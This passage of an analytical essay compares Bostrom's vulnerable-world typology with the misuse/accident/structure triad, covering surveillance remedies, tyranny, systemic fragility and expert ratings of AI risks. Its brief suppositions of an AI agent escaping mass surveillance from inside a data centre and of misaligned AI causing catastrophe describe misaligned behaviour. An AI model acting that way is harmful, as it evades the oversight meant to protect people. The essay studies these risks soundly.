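AI is also central to the most drastic defence that Bostrom considers against Type-1 vulnerabilities (easy destruction). In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody has to wear a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby, and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder of the other uses a government might find for such a system.

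Without AI, the Panopticon would need a vast number of human watchers. Bostrom supposes that with AI the price might fall to $140 per person a year, but this is not an estimate of the current cost. For today's population, it comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, which is roughly 1 per cent of world output and a smaller share than the United States devotes to fire.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. If the software wrongly flagged one person in ten thousand each day, officers would have to check more than 800,000 innocent people daily. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, the apocalyptic residual would be about 8,000 people. He expects that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

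Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could protect a despot from rebellion, let an intolerant majority stamp out unusual ways of life, or make people blandly conventional because they know everything is on record. He still sees a reason to build such a system before any black ball appears, because building it would take years and the warning might be only hours or days. This could happen if a blogger worked out how to turn a newly published result into a weapon. A government could build the system and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. To reduce this risk, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the data. He also thinks a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

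*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that a government with such powers need not use them to stop a pandemic, and might even start one to keep its position. It proposes relying on vaccines, protective equipment and stronger immune systems instead. Defenders of Bostrom answered that a Type-1 vulnerability exists only if such protections have failed to prevent devastation, and that he offers surveillance as one consideration, not a final recommendation. Both points are fair readings of his paper, but they don't address the worry that giving governments these powers might not prevent a catastrophe at all.

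The Panopticon would also bring back the problem of AI as an actor. A system that watched nearly everyone and could direct armed police would have the sort of access that the *Playbook* warns about. It would also be much better at catching a person with a flask than at catching an AI agent working inside a data centre.

In 2023, Nielsen asked whether "provably beneficial surveillance" could be designed to protect liberty as well as life. He was responding to proposals for provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if good actors built all the AI. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He was surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seemed to have done to individuals, although Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens.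 He doesn't consider them models, and he sees plenty of room for improvement because most surveillance has had little outside oversight, no competition and no division of work between bodies with different motives.

Nielsen says that a general system with humane values built in is beyond current understanding, but by 2026 he could point to some promising pieces. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could let a DNA company check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without anybody reading the order. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could let weapons inspectors confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

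Both examples work because the question is narrow and the inspectors know what they are looking for. Software that searched for preparations for mass destruction by any means would have no list of signs to search for, especially if an AI had just invented the weapon. Privacy would also be hardest to guarantee in that case, because the system would have to examine everything.

Another approach is to protect places instead of watching people. Nielsen credits Carl Shulman with the observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs roughly $1,000 per square foot, about the same as property in San Francisco. If biological disasters became common, rich countries could probably afford to make many buildings much safer. Cleaner air would protect people whether the germ came from an extremist, a careless scientist or an AI system, but it wouldn't protect them from a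 bomb.

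## Harms that one or both classifications leave out

### Harms below the threshold

Bostrom's typology covers almost none of the harm that technology has done so far, because his definition of civilizational devastation requires the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of half its economic output. Even the death of everyone in the United States would not qualify, since the country has about 4 per cent of the world's population and produces about a quarter of its output. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and at that rate they would take about a thousand years to reach the threshold for deaths.

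Most harm from AI is smaller still. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The authority's tools included an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt. Bostrom's typology leaves out this scandal, as well as fraud and the loss of privacy, but the triad covers all three.

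Bostrom's high threshold suits his question, since a benefits scandal couldn't justify near-total surveillance or an authority above states. It becomes a problem when people use his types to decide which harms deserve attention. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 1.2 billion people means 1.2 million expected deaths a year, about as many as road crashes cause, but his typology covers only the catastrophe.

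The two kinds of harm may also be impossible to separate cleanly. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that nobody understands society well enough to say which smaller disasters would change humanity's course, since forecasters struggle to predict economic output even a year ahead. They think a field that looks for one hazard that could kill everybody "will end up writing science fiction". Liu and colleagues add that unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make countries less able to cooperate against the larger dangers.

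Bostrom's threshold also counts only human deaths and economic output. He concedes in a footnote that technology's net effect is harder to assess for animals than for people, because factory farms mistreat large numbers of animals. Under the triad, whether factory farming counts as misuse or as no harm depends on whether one thinks it unethical.

Both schemes leave out the harm that comes from lacking a technology. In another footnote, Bostrom describes a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which the world is already losing value so fast that natural processes are the bigger disaster. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today might accept it because those people are steadily dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year, so total deaths reach the number in Bostrom's threshold in roughly 20 years. This isn't usually called a collapse because new births replace the people who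 die. But slowing invention down would delay cures as well as black balls.

### Lasting tyranny

Rulers who used AI to stay in power for centuries could do terrible harm without killing many people. Bostrom comes closest to this case in a footnote about rulers with AI police and robot workers, but he counts the case as Type-2a (powerful actors) only if their killings together reach the threshold. He adds that such rulers would often have less reason to kill, because the police could keep them in power anyway and automation would let them give every citizen a high standard of living for a small share of national income.

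This is reassuring about massacres but not about tyranny. A dictatorship with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI police cut the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, its chance of lasting a century would rise to 90 per cent, and such regimes would survive for a thousand years on average. Bostrom's typology has no type for either regime. The triad classifies the repression in both cases as misuse, however long it lasts, as with the Chinese government's use of predictive policing against the Uyghurs.

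Bostrom's stricter version of the hypothesis counts the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as a catastrophe, so a worldwide tyranny could qualify. It would still fit the typology badly, because Types 1, 2a and 2b all describe what happens in the semi-anarchic default condition. A world government that watches everybody is no longer in that condition, since it has the policing and global governance that Bostrom prescribes. The seizure of power could be Type-2a if AI gave ordinary governments a strong incentive to make their rule permanent, but the tyranny itself would not belong to any type.

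Bostrom recognizes the danger of lasting tyranny. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, he writes, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The best defence of his typology is that he treats tyranny as a possible harm of the remedies and weighs it separately from the vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable way to organize a paper, but it leaves the typology incomplete as a list of ways that technology could ruin the future, particularly since the same tools can prevent catastrophes and support tyranny. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance able to catch someone engineering a pandemic would also let a totalitarian regime identify exactly whom to repress.

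### Who would hold the power

Some scholars of politics object to Bostrom's whole approach. As background, Sears (2020) proposed in *Existential security* that governments should treat human-made threats to civilization as a matter of security, with the aim of protecting humankind. He thought a national security approach could make such threats worse.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but worry about where it leads. Sears had relied on securitization theory, which holds that leaders can justify measures normal politics would not allow by presenting something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value. Hobson and Corry note that this pattern developed around sovereign states and looming threats. A risk, unlike a threat, can be distant and uncertain. If all of humanity needs protection from everything that might one day endanger it, the exceptional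 measures could spread everywhere and never end. They call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign so far of where this thinking may lead, citing the planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing it describes.

Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for humanity. People differ greatly in how much danger they face and how much they create, and talk of a single endangered species hides this. They fear that a "global security elite" would protect humanity from within the existing hierarchy of states, and that the interests of the strongest would pass for everybody's. The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives this worry some support. The United States and its allies justified it by citing weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, and nobody could stop them.

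Cremer and Kemp also object that Bostrom's surveillance system could fall into the hands of an authoritarian state, a risk that some people would find acceptable and others appalling. They don't think a small field, based mostly at elite universities and funded largely by the very rich, should decide whether the risk is acceptable, and they want citizens with different values to deliberate about it.

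Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against stronger policing and global governance. He says he has added one reason in favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he warns readers not to assume the objections are weak because he doesn't discuss them. The reason also supports only narrow powers. Police would need only to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, and a global authority would need only to resolve disputes that would otherwise end in devastation.

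The strength of this defence depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose the chance of a black ball devastating civilization this century is 10 per cent, and surveillance would cut it to 2 per cent. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is as bad as devastation would accept surveillance only if it added less than 8 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad would accept up to 16 points. Hobson and Corry don't estimate either risk, so they haven't shown that the trade is bad. Their criticism of how Bostrom frames the choice is stronger. Apart from the mass killings in his footnote, he gives names only to catastrophes that stronger government could prevent, not to those it could cause.

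### Collapse without a dangerous invention

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments in many countries. The crash involved no attack and no dangerous technology. Most services recovered within days, but a much larger failure of this kind might cause a civilization to collapse even if it never drew a black ball.

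In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain. He presents this as a fifth possibility beside Bostrom's four types. The danger comes from balls accumulating after they are drawn from the urn, and every one of them can be white or gray, so even a proof that no black ball exists would not rule it out.

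If a system needs all of its N parts and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with 10 parts has about a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance. Giving every part an independent backup would reduce the 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But backups that run the same software as the original parts and fail for the same reason don't reduce the risk.

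Manheim uses farming to illustrate the growth of dependence. An old family farm needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and when one of these failed, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour who was having a better year. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized chips and the factories that make them, an internet connection and software on remote servers. If the servers went down, a dairy farmer might not know what feed was in stock. Because the same failure would affect many farms at once, fewer neighbours would be able to help.

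He states three assumptions, and the hypothesis fails if any of them is false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or communications, must keep trading resilience for efficiency. Economic growth must not make resources so abundant that resilience becomes cheap. Some weaknesses must stay hard to see in advance.

For fragility to end in collapse, people must also be unable to go back to simpler methods, for example because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who knew how to use them have retired. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and they must either spread from system to system or share a cause. Car manufacturers discovered a shared cause of failure after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. They had tried to protect their supply chains, but all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had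 shut.

Moderate spending on safety could lead to a larger failure, because it prevents the small failures that would have exposed a weakness before people built further on top of it. Companies also have too little reason to spend more. Suppose a firm's failure would wipe out its own $10 million value and cost other people $100 million, and a $300,000 safeguard would cut the chance of failure by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $100,000 to the firm and $1.1 million to society, so the firm doesn't buy it.

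This last step fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of structural risk almost exactly, and Manheim compares collapse to an avalanche, as they do. The pigment factory fits less well. The manufacturers wanted to remove such weaknesses but didn't know this one existed. One company might also have removed it by opening a second factory, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the danger wasn't structural. The structural class covers the reasons people underinvest in resilience, but not dependencies that nobody can see, which would build up even without competition.

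The accident class doesn't quite cover them either, because it focuses on the one system that misbehaved. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" fits them better. It holds that disasters should be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) concludes that if AI turned the whole world into such a system, catastrophic failures would be the default.

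Manheim thinks the fragile world is compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis and would be one kind of vulnerable world. Among Bostrom's types it most resembles Type-2b (many small harms), because each actor adds a little fragility and the total is ruinous. The remedies differ, though. Preventive policing would not help, because there is nobody to catch. Global governance might help, and so would research into technologies that make systems more resilient. But a world government could add to the fragility because, as Bostrom warns, it would be a "single point of failure".

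Manheim doesn't claim that the risk is critical yet, and the 2020 pandemic is some evidence that it wasn't at the time. The pandemic disrupted factories, shipping and travel almost everywhere at once, yet world output fell by only about 3 per cent and recovered the next year. But it was a single shock, and it left machines and power stations intact. A stronger reason for doubt is that engineers can design for resilience when they try, as they did with computer networks. Manheim replies that they design against the failures they expect. The forum post *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* links his idea to later work on "polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and worsen one another.

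### Several causes and no scale

The triad has the opposite weakness to Bostrom's typology, because it leaves out the size of a harm, how many people could cause it, and whether catastrophe is the normal result. In the case of the 500 careless people with a button, the label "accident" does not show that a slip is almost certain.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe could fairly reply that they wanted to show policymakers where to intervene, and that anyone can rate the size of a harm separately. A harder problem is that many harms have several causes. In the Dutch scandal, officials were trying to catch fraud and had no malice, but using nationality as a warning sign was arguably unethical and therefore misuse under the essay's broad definition. The algorithm worked as designed, but few of its designers can have wanted it to ruin innocent families, so the result looks like an accident. Politicians had also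 created structural pressure by demanding a crackdown after earlier frauds. All of these descriptions are accurate, and the triad gives no way to judge which matters most.

The largest effort to sort AI risks by cause has met the same difficulty. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It codes each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes an "Other" code for risks whose cause is ambiguous or whose source doesn't specify the intent.

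In the first release of the database, in 2024, AI systems caused about half of the risks and humans about a third. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up a little over a third, and more than a quarter had no clear intent. These shares measure how often writers mention a kind of risk, not how dangerous it is. Even so, a scheme that relies on intent needs more information to classify more than a quarter of the listed risks.

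The codes also have no category for competition. The repository defines an intentional risk as one that arises from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". By that definition, a driver who knows that burning petrol warms the planet causes harm intentionally, as a terrorist does. Structural risk therefore gets the same code as misuse. The repository's second classification, by subject, covers some structural risk separately, with an entry for the race between AI developers.

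### How experts rate the listed risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 groups of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk between 2025 and 2030, both if governments and companies carry on as they are and if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions.

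| Risk | As things are | With precautions | Class in the triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Misuse or accident |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | Misuse |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | Structure, or misuse if someone seizes power |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Accident |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Structure |

The order of the rows means little, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap. The first row exists because the triad's classes also overlap. Saeri and colleagues put a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong in both categories.

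Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Most of the five are mainly structural, and the experts often blamed self-reinforcing advantages, such as those of companies that both build AI and profit from it. But knowing that a risk is structural apparently tells people little about whether ordinary precautions will work. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the most plainly structural risk on the list, fell by more than half.

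These percentages include events far smaller than Bostrom's threshold. The survey counted any event with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. Bostrom's threshold is about 1,200 times that number of deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The tournaments asked different people different questions, so the stricter definition doesn't explain the whole gap, but most of the survey's risks would probably not meet Bostrom's standard.

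The survey counted some harms that Bostrom's threshold omits. Its definition of a catastrophe included "authoritarian lock-in" alongside a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues suspect that lock-in is far worse, perhaps closer to 100 million deaths. Almost a quarter of the experts named power centralization among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. However, the 18 per cent in the table also covers the unfair distribution of wealth, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of tyranny.

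All the figures are averages of personal judgments, and experts rated severity only for risks in their own field, which may lead them to overrate those risks. The survey also asked about harm to AI systems, but its severity scale covered only harm to people and their institutions. The experts disagreed about whether the question concerned the AI systems or the humans around them, and Saeri and colleagues left the answers out of their main charts.
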